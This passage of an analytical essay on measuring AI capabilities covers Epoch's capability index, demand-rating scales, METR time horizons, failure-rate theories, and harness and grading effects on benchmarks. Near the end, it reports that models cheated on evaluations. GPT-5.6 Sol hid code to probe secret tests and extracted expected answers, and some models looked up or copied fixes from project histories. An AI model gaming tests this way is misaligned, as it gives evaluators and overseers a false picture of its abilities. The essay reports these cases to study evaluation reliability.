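People want the index to show the rate of progress as well as a ranking. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index, but it still treats a change in the slope of the trend as a sign of faster or slower progress.

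In 2026 a critic argued that the index can order models but can't measure the distances between them, much as Michell had argued about psychological tests. The distances depend on the link function, the curve that turns $C - D$ into a score. Three models in the previous section scored 60%, 70% and 80% on one benchmark. With the logistic curve and $\alpha = 1$, the first two are 0.44 units of capability apart and the last two are 0.54 apart. With a straight line, the two distances would be equal.

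The data do not show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 87% of the variance, compared with 86% for the logistic curve. They say they chose the simplest approach to see whether it would be informative.

The choice of curve may have little effect on the overall pattern. The critic found that replacing each model's index with its rank hardly changes the graph, because the two correlate at 0.97. But rank is a poor measure of progress, because a company could raise its best model's rank by 99 places by first releasing 99 slightly worse versions.

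Because benchmarks differ in steepness, 10 index points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so it is hard to say what makes two 10-point gains equally impressive. Distances would have a clear meaning if all benchmarks were equally steep. In the Rasch model, the strictest form of item response theory, $\alpha = 1$ for every benchmark, and each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The critic points out that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions, and equal steps in answering mathematics questions need not be equal steps in mathematical ability.

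Epoch has some evidence that the index reflects more than its own assumptions. Ho and colleagues gave the method no information about dates, yet the capability it estimated for the best models rose at a fairly steady rate. When they dropped benchmarks at random and recalculated, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all of them. The index also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but not that the units are equal, because the recalculated versions all use the same curve.

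### The apparent acceleration of 2024

The question of distances matters when measuring how fast models improve. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This acceleration is uncertain because, in their own tests on simulated histories where progress never sped up, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

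The critic suggests that the benchmarks may have changed instead. Around 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Benchmark designers also produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models well. The critic calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

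Steeper benchmarks shouldn't matter if the fitting procedure estimates their steepness correctly. Suppose a new generation of models raises the score on a benchmark from 27% to 73%, which is a change of 2 in $\alpha(C-D)$. If the benchmark's true steepness is 2, capability rose by 1 unit. But if the procedure puts the steepness at 1, it will estimate a rise of 2 units, and progress will look twice as fast as it was. Ho and colleagues' procedure pulls its estimates towards zero to keep them from becoming extreme. When the critic removed that pull, the newer benchmarks came out about twice as steep as the older ones. The critic admits that this result is far from conclusive, and it doesn't show how much of the acceleration would disappear with better estimates.

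Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the acceleration in four measures and found it in the index, METR's time horizon and a separate mathematics index, but not in WeirdML. In the three that showed it, two straight lines described progress best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

Epoch's explanation is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused their training on. Epoch also warns that the WeirdML data from before reasoning models covers only about a year. The critic sees WeirdML as closer to a control, because it is a single benchmark with a shallow curve, so no change of tests could have bent its trend. Both explanations fit the data. Running one broad, unchanged set of tests on models from before and after 2024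 could help distinguish them by showing whether the bend remains.

Epoch says the three measures that showed faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies have focused their training. Progress on those tasks probably did speed up, but it is much less certain that AI systems in general began to improve twice as fast.

### A cause or a summary

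All of these methods would find a general factor even if models had no general capability. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each benchmark draws equally on 60 of them chosen at random. Two benchmarks would share about 36 skills and correlate at about 0.6, close to the averages that Burnell and colleagues and Kearns found. Factor analysis would report one factor with loadings of about 0.77, but no single thing in any model would correspond to it. The factor would only summarise how many of the 100 skills a model has and how strong those skills are.

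The factor could also reflect a cause outside the model. A company with more money can afford a larger model, more data and better engineers, all of which may improve unrelated skills. A capability index would then resemble family income in the hiring example, which explains the correlations but is not an ability.

Good predictions don't establish that many scores reveal one underlying capability, because a summary of the scores can predict well too. One research team collected the answers of 65 models to more than 100,000 items. The team used a version of item response theory with several abilities instead of one. From a model's answers to 16 well-chosen items, they could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7%.

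The factor also depends on which systems researchers compare. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds humans to Epoch's scale and finds that a single difficulty scale no longer works, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. It therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Language models may fit a single scale partly because companies build and train them in similar ways.

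Researchers would have to change the factor $C$ to find out whether it causes the scores. If it is a real capability that produces them, a rise from 140 to 150 should take a model from about 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, whether its developers made the model larger, gave it better data or let it think for longer. If longer thinking instead produced the whole gain on ARC-AGI but none on WeirdML, while a larger model gained on both, $C$ would be a summary of several things that usually improve together.

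Model families offer an easy way to begin. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama, each containing models of several sizes trained by the same recipe, to estimate how capability grows with training computation. Researchers could use the same families to check whether extra computation moves the score on every benchmark along its predicted curve. This would test only one way of raising $C$, so they would have to repeat the test with changes to the data or the thinking time.

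Kearns states that the thesis provides no basis for causal claims, and proposes intervening on the parts of a model linked to a capability. Finding that every score falls when one such part is disabled would prove little by itself, because disabling a part the model needs to read the question would have the same effect. The theory predicts that the scores will change in proportion to their loadings. If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, removing one unit of the factor should lower the three standardised scores by those amounts, and strengthening the same part should raise them in the same proportions.

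## Theories that predict which tasks a model will fail

Some AI researchers have started from the properties of a task, as Embretson did with matrix puzzles, and tried to predict whether a language model will succeed at it.

Such a theory gains support when its risky predictions come true. A prediction is risky if it would probably be false if the theory were wrong. Almost any theory implies that models fail more often on harder tasks, so confirming that proves little. A prediction that a model will solve 80% of the tasks that take people 93 minutes could easily be wrong, so confirming it would be stronger evidence.

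### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating test items. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a description and three sample items for every level.

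In one false-belief test, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. The test might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating thousands of items by hand would cost too much, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Each item also has a nineteenth figure, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

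The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale by grouping the items by level and calculating the share it solved at each level. An item that requires a lot of chemistry may also require difficult arithmetic, so at each level they keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to these shares, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 items, 62% of which it solved.

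Unlike an average, an ability score of this kind doesn't depend on how many items the test has at each level. If a tester repeated the level 5 items 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because Llama would solve the same share of items at each level. The score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas Epoch's index does.

The curve does depend on a large assumption. The researchers add an invented data point at level 20, far above the level of any real item, where every model fails everything, and they give this point half the total weight in the fit. Scores above 5, which the best models reach on some scales, must depend a good deal on this choice.

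### How well the ratings predict

If a model has an ability of 2 and an item demands 4, we would expect the model to fail and could identify the ability that fell short. For making predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues recommend a random forest, a small program made up of decision trees that vote. They trained one for each of 15 models, using the 19 figures for each item and the model's record of successes and failures.

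They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. They compared the ratings with two methods that used the text of the question: a language model trained to predict success, and a simpler program that used numerical representations of the words.

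| Method | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The last column is the best test because the program had seen no results from the benchmark it was predicting. The word-based program did no better than guessing, while the ratings still had some predictive value, so they evidently capture something about difficulty that carries over between benchmarks. The ratings worked better for some models than for others, with 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model.

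Microsoft, which helped develop the method, says in its article *ADeLe* that the method predicts how models like GPT-4o will perform on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy. This looks like a misreading of the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. On new tasks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.85.

### What the ratings leave open

The researchers describe their explanations as causal, but good predictions don't establish that. A random forest can use any pattern in the ratings that improves its predictions, so its success doesn't confirm that a model fails an item because one ability was too low. It also doesn't show that models have 18 separate abilities, since six of the scales predict almost as well as all 18. To test the causal claim, someone could take problems a model solves, raise only the demand for quantitative reasoning, and check whether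 its success rate falls as the model's curve predicts. Embretson did much the same when she built new puzzles from her theory.

A language model, GPT-4o, rated what each task demands. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, at 0.86 on average, though the paper calls this figure a rank correlation in one place and a different index of agreement in another. But people and GPT-4o could agree about what a task demands and both be wrong about what makes it hard for a machine.

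GPT-4o may also give high ratings to the kind of item that language models tend to get wrong, without identifying which demand causes the errors. Consistent with this, it was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, although Llama-3.1-405B came close at 0.87. GPT-4o's ratings of how unusual an item is deserve particular caution, because it has no list of what the other models trained on. Repeating the study with human ratings, or with those of a very different model, would show how much the results depend on the rater.

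In a 2026 essay that followed the study's publication in *Nature*, the ADeLe Team used the scales to check 14 benchmarks against their designers' claims. For each benchmark, the team listed the abilities its designers said it measured and the abilities it measured according to the scales, then divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest share was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench, and the share was zero for nine of the 14. The designers may have described their benchmarks loosely, and the results depend on the same ratings by GPT-4o. Still, the comparison is an easy way to find a reasoning test that mostly requires knowledge.

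### Failures derived from how a model learned

An older theory started from how models are trained instead of from a list of abilities. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that this training should affect a model's performance even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. They predicted that a model would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text and when the task was common in its training data.

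They tested this with a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". Anyone who can decode one sentence this way can decode any other, however odd. But GPT-4 decoded the text correctly 51% of the time when it was a likely sequence of words, and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

This was a risky prediction, and it came true. Someone who thought GPT-4 was following the rule for shifting letters would have expected the same accuracy on both kinds of text. But the theory didn't predict the size of the gap, so accuracies of 40% and 30% would have supported it almost as well.

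In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1. It decoded ciphers much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely texts to 92% on the most likely, and it wrote longer reasoning for unlikely ones. Its performance mostly no longer depended on how common a task was, though it still did on some harder versions.

The theory gives a reason to expect some change, because reasoning models are also trained on a different objective, giving correct answers. But it doesn't predict how much of the old weakness a given amount of this training removes. The results also come from old models, and a newer model may decode every sentence in the original test. The test would then be too easy to show whether likely answers still have an advantage, and researchers would need longer texts or stranger ciphers.

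### Tasks measured in human time

One of the 18 demand scales rates how long a task would take a person. The ADeLe Team point out that METR published a similar idea a few weeks after their preprint, but used measured times instead of ratings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

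METR's original collection had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which take people from a few seconds to many hours. METR timed skilled people on many of the tasks and estimated the times for others. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, regardless of how long the model takes, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the model should solve 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks.

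This is Epoch's formula, with the logarithm of $h$ as the model's capability and the logarithm of $t$ as the task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch infers it from the scores of other models. Once somebody has timed a new task, METR's curve gives a model's chance of solving it. The curve does not explain why success falls in this way, and it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

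### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Long tasks would then be hard because they contain many steps, any of which can ruin the whole attempt. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day would have a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

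Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so Ord speaks of an agent's half-life. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

METR's curve has two adjustable numbers for each model, but this one has only one. That makes the theory riskier, because the 50% horizon fixes all the others. To find the 80% horizon, set $S$ to 0.8 and solve for $t$:

$$0.8 = 2^{-T_{80}/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

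The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 51% chance of completing all three.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the theory predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, a difference Ord reasonably considered within the margin of error. He also noted that METR's 50% and 80% horizons were growing at almost the same rate, which the theory explains if the failure rate halves at regular intervals. But any curve that keeps its shape as models improve would explain this equally well.

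Earlier results had already cast doubt on the theory. Kwa and colleagues reported that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but the theory predicts that they should be only 3.1 times shorter. Chance could explain a difference that large for a single model, but the ratio was higher than predicted for all of these models.

### The prediction fails

The half-life theory's prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The model's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, so the theory predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

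Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than a half-life predicts, and more reliable on long ones. On 27-minute tasks, the theory gives it a 94% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 80%. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, the theory gives it a 6% chance, while METR's curve gives about 31%.

The estimate of 289 minutes is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to about 20 hours. METR also reads the 27 minutes off its fitted curve rather than measuring it separately. However, the curve could have matched Ord's ratio of 0.32 if the data had supported a $\beta$ of about 1.22, but the two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58.

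In early 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, summarises the work that persuaded him. Fergus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is Ord's. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the failure rate falls over time, as with a machine whose faulty parts break in the first week. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' failure rates probably fall systematically during a task.

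### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

That conclusion may have been too quick, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, 29% of attempts fail in the first hour, 23% of the remaining ones in the second, 18% in the third and 14% in the fourth. The rate seems to fall because the surviving attempts are increasingly on the easier tasks.

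Ord had pointed this out in a footnote in 2025 and had raised a similar doubt about people. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time when the task was 90 minutes long. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may recover from mistakes better than AI agents do, or the results may just reflect a mix of strong and weak workers.

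Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with a $\beta$ of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. So we can't determine from the curve for Opus 4.5 whether the model's failure rate falls during a task, even with more data of the same kind.

Running a model on the same task several times does help predict whether it will fail that task. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian looked at METR's repeated runs and found that in 83% of cases a model either always solved the task or always failed it. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and tasks that take people the same time were equally hard for a model. Such tasks therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model.

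Repeated runs can also test a milder version of Ord's theory, in which every task has its own constant failure rate. A model would then be as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. In the example with two half-lives, both chances are 55%. By the same reasoning, the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Agustín Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3.

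So the milder theory also seems to fail, but in the opposite direction from what Hamilton's curves suggest. The factor would be more than 4 if the failure rate fell during a task, and a factor below 4 suggests that the rate rises. In Zhao's own analysis, none of the models showed clear evidence of a falling rate, and the five best models in METR's original data all showed evidence of a rising one.

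This result disappears in METR's newer data if Zhao uses only the tasks that METR actually timed. It also assumes that a longer task is more of the same work as a shorter one, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Runs that fail together because of a shared technical fault would also make the factor too small, although Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing runs that METR started at different times. Even if the pattern is real, it may arise because errors build up as the model works, or because tasks get harder for a model faster than they get longer for a person. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give models the same task cut to several lengths.

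Jonas Moss found that allowing for differences between tasks of the same length changes a model's 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the horizon is for a typical task or for the average over all tasks. A company that wants 80% reliability needs to know which of the two a reported horizon describes.

### Why the horizon grows exponentially

The horizons of the best models have doubled every few months, which looks like explosive progress. The critic who questioned the distances on Epoch's index thinks the exponential may come from the people METR timed. On this account, the time a person needs multiplies with each step in difficulty:

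$$\log t = \text{difficulty} - \text{ability of the person}$$

A model whose ability rises by equal steps would then master tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so its time horizon would grow exponentially while its ability grew linearly.

The critic has some evidence for this. Psychologists often find that times on test questions vary multiplicatively in this way. On the same tasks from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. A "one-hour task" therefore takes an hour only for a particular group of people. If the engineers were ten times as fast on every task, timing them instead would divide each model's horizon by ten and leave the doubling time unchanged.

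The critic also shows that the share of METR's tasks a model solves rises by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of the model's time horizon. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR chose tasks whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from seconds to hours. Each doubling therefore brings a similar number of new tasks within reach, regardless of why some tasks take people longer.

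Two Claude models best illustrate the critic's point. METR later estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Few people would measure intelligence that way. But minutes of work may be the right unit for an employer who pays by the hour, provided the tasks resemble the employer's own. METR's figures also depend on whether it counts runs in which the model cheated.

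This account keeps METR's curve and changes only what the scale means, so it makes no new prediction about which tasks a model will fail. The critic admits that the calculations work under either interpretation. The account does make a testable claim about people, that a fast worker is quicker than a slow one by roughly the same factor on easy and hard tasks. METR's factor of ten comes from a single comparison, so it can't show whether the factor stays constant.

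A writer on the same forum has tried to explain the trend by what happens inside the tasks. In this theory, human time is a rough count of the subtasks that a task contains, drawn from a large pool. If the model can't do a fraction $P$ of the pool, its chance of completing a task with $n$ subtasks is

$$S = (1-P)^n.$$

A model that can't do 2% of subtasks should succeed half the time on tasks made up of 34 of them. If that share, $P$, fell to 1%, the model should succeed half the time on tasks with 69 subtasks. The horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, therefore doubles whenever $P$ halves. The author's best guess is that $P$ shrinks because developers have trained models on exponentially growing amounts of data.

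The theory explains better than Ord's why repeated runs usually agree, since a model that can't do a subtask will fail every time it tries a task that includes it. But averaged over many tasks, success still follows Ord's half-life curve, so the theory predicts the same ratio of 0.32 and fails on Opus 4.5 for the same reason. Assuming that some kinds of task draw on harder pools of subtasks than others could fix this, but would make the prediction less definite.

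More distinctively, it predicts that practice in software and mathematics will help little with medical discovery or controlling a robot, because the subtasks are different. It also predicts that the horizon will grow more slowly once developers can no longer increase data and computing power as fast as before, which the author expects "quite soon". This forecast gives no date or rate, so it is hard to say when it would have failed. A better test would plot each model's horizon against the amount of relevant training data instead of the date, but the developers of the leading models rarely publish that amount.

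## Causes of a score other than the model's ability

The theories in the previous section all start from a record of which tasks a model solved and which it failed. Some entries in that record have little to do with the model. A run can fail because the test computer ran out of memory, and a correct patch can fail because the grading software checks for the wrong thing. Testers can find such causes by changing one factor at a time.

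### Memory limits

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a model does jobs on a computer by typing commands. It works inside a container, a closed-off part of a server, and the benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to allot the container for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded its allotment, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short excesses.

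To measure how much resource limits affect scores, Anthropic ran an agentic coding benchmark under six settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

Most of the gain did not come from fewer crashes, although the crash rate fell by almost as much as the score rose, from 5.8% to 0.5%. Tripling the allotment cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1%, but any change in the score was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed were likely to fail anyway. Removing the limit then cut crashes by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing at this second step had succeeded, those runs would account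 for less than half of the rise.

The rest came from solutions that only work with plenty of memory. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that tend to use little memory to models that make good use of tools that need a lot of it.

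Counting only the crashes would have given the wrong explanation for the 6 points, much as a profile can mislead an engineer about a multithreaded program. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The company found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested anyone else's. It advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

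### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation behind the benchmark published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

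The scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The two headline figures differ in a further respect, because 62.7% comes from the "max" setting for reasoning effort and 99.9% from "high". The full results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

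| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the other raises the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort, so the effect of the harness can't be given as a single figure. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but 0.6 in the other. A likely reason is that a model that loses its reasoning after every move, as in the Standard harness, must work the game out again each time, so how long it thinks matters a lot. That doesn't explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

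OpenAI had diagnosed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff read through the model's games and noticed that the harness discarded all private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. They built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI gives a score only for both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later runs of Astra were consistent with its result.

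Astra's 99.9% shows that 62.7% was not the most the model could do. The fair comparison with its predecessor, Sol, is 62.7% to 7.8%, because both scores came from the Standard harness. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake and admits that the outlet had made it too. The 99.9% isn't good evidence of a lead over other companies' models either, because Nvidia, according to TNW, built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

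Which score to use depends on the claim it is meant to support. ARC Prize wants to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should manage with the bare interface. A customer who will use Astra with its memory features on has more reason to look at the score measured with them on.

A company can also raise a score without improving the model, by running the test with several settings and publishing the best result. If six settings are equally good and each result varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best of the six will on average be about 2.5 points too high. TNW cites Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing".

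### Broken items

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly in the six months to early 2026, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, wanted to know whether the models' ability explained the remaining failures. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 items that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these items.

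Most of the faults were tests that required something the task description didn't mention. In one item, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another, the original developers had fixed three issues at once. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 items that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to 82 items, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Nobody audited the other 362. OpenAI's sample would tend to miss faults that make an item too easy, because o3 would have passed those items every time. METR's maintainers found many faults of that kind when they rejected patches that had passed the tests.

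OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public items as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of these broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged item, and their verdicts put the number of broken items at 249. From these two counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items are broken, a figure that is now widely quoted.

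Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, led to a new version. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this version corrects 135 problems and drops another 12, leaving 338.

| Benchmark | Reported share | Share of what | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% | the 138 items o3 often failed | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 27.4% | all 731 public items | 200 |
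| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 34.1% | all 731 public items | 249 |
| FrontierMath | 42% | the 350 original problems | 147 |

A model can score above 70% on a benchmark with 30% broken items, because it can pass some of the broken ones. The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so even if only 200 of the 731 items are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some broken items have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Without these items, both groups' counts of broken items fall to around 24%. That is at the top of the range in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, where an independent reviewer of the whole set estimates that 15% to 24% of the items are unsolvable.

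Correcting faulty items works as an experiment, because the same models can be scored with and without the faults. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores were higher across the board but the models ranked in a similar order. So the faults had made the models look worse at mathematics than they were, and had affected them fairly evenly. But Epoch also removed problems, so part of the change may come from a different mix of problems.

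### How testers mark the answers

Two testers can agree on everything a model did and still report very different results. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

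If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the horizon is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is this wide because several of the long tasks have no other attempts. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

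Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure gives the rate at which the model completes tasks without cheating, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly. A tester has to close the loophole and run the task again to find out.

Hyrax (2026) reports second-hand that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined Claude Opus 4.8's results on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had looked up the fix in the project's stored history or on the web for 63% of the items it solved. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Items with looked-up fixes had contributed about 55 points to the original score, but the score fell by only about 14, so the model could apparently have solved most of those items without looking up the fix. The restriction may also have blocked honest uses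 of the web, such as reading documentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the project histories.

Grading is less stable when a language model does it. Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, rates whether a solution is "tasteful". A tasteful solution must score above a cutoff on a rubric and be less than twice as long as a reference solution. Luu had a coding agent repeat the grading ten times for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, using what the agent identified as the original grading model. The solutions were unchanged, but the new verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading instead, the number of solutions rated tasteful fell by more than half for both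 models.

The cutoffs on solution length make this worse. One model passed with 121 lines against a reference of 61, and one more line would have failed it. On another item the reference changes a single line, which the benchmark counts as two (one deleted and one added), so a solution can have at most three lines. Claude Opus 4.7 failed that item with what looks to Luu like the reference solution spread over several lines for readability. Random grading errors partly cancel out over many items, but this grader is still too unreliable for a difference as small as the one between 25.0% and 24.4%, in a result Luu saw people share, to be meaningful.

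### Items the model has seen before

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified, using up to 15 turns per item to elicit details. All three reproduced fixes or descriptions for some items. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact pattern used in the fix and the numbers of the lines that the fix changed.

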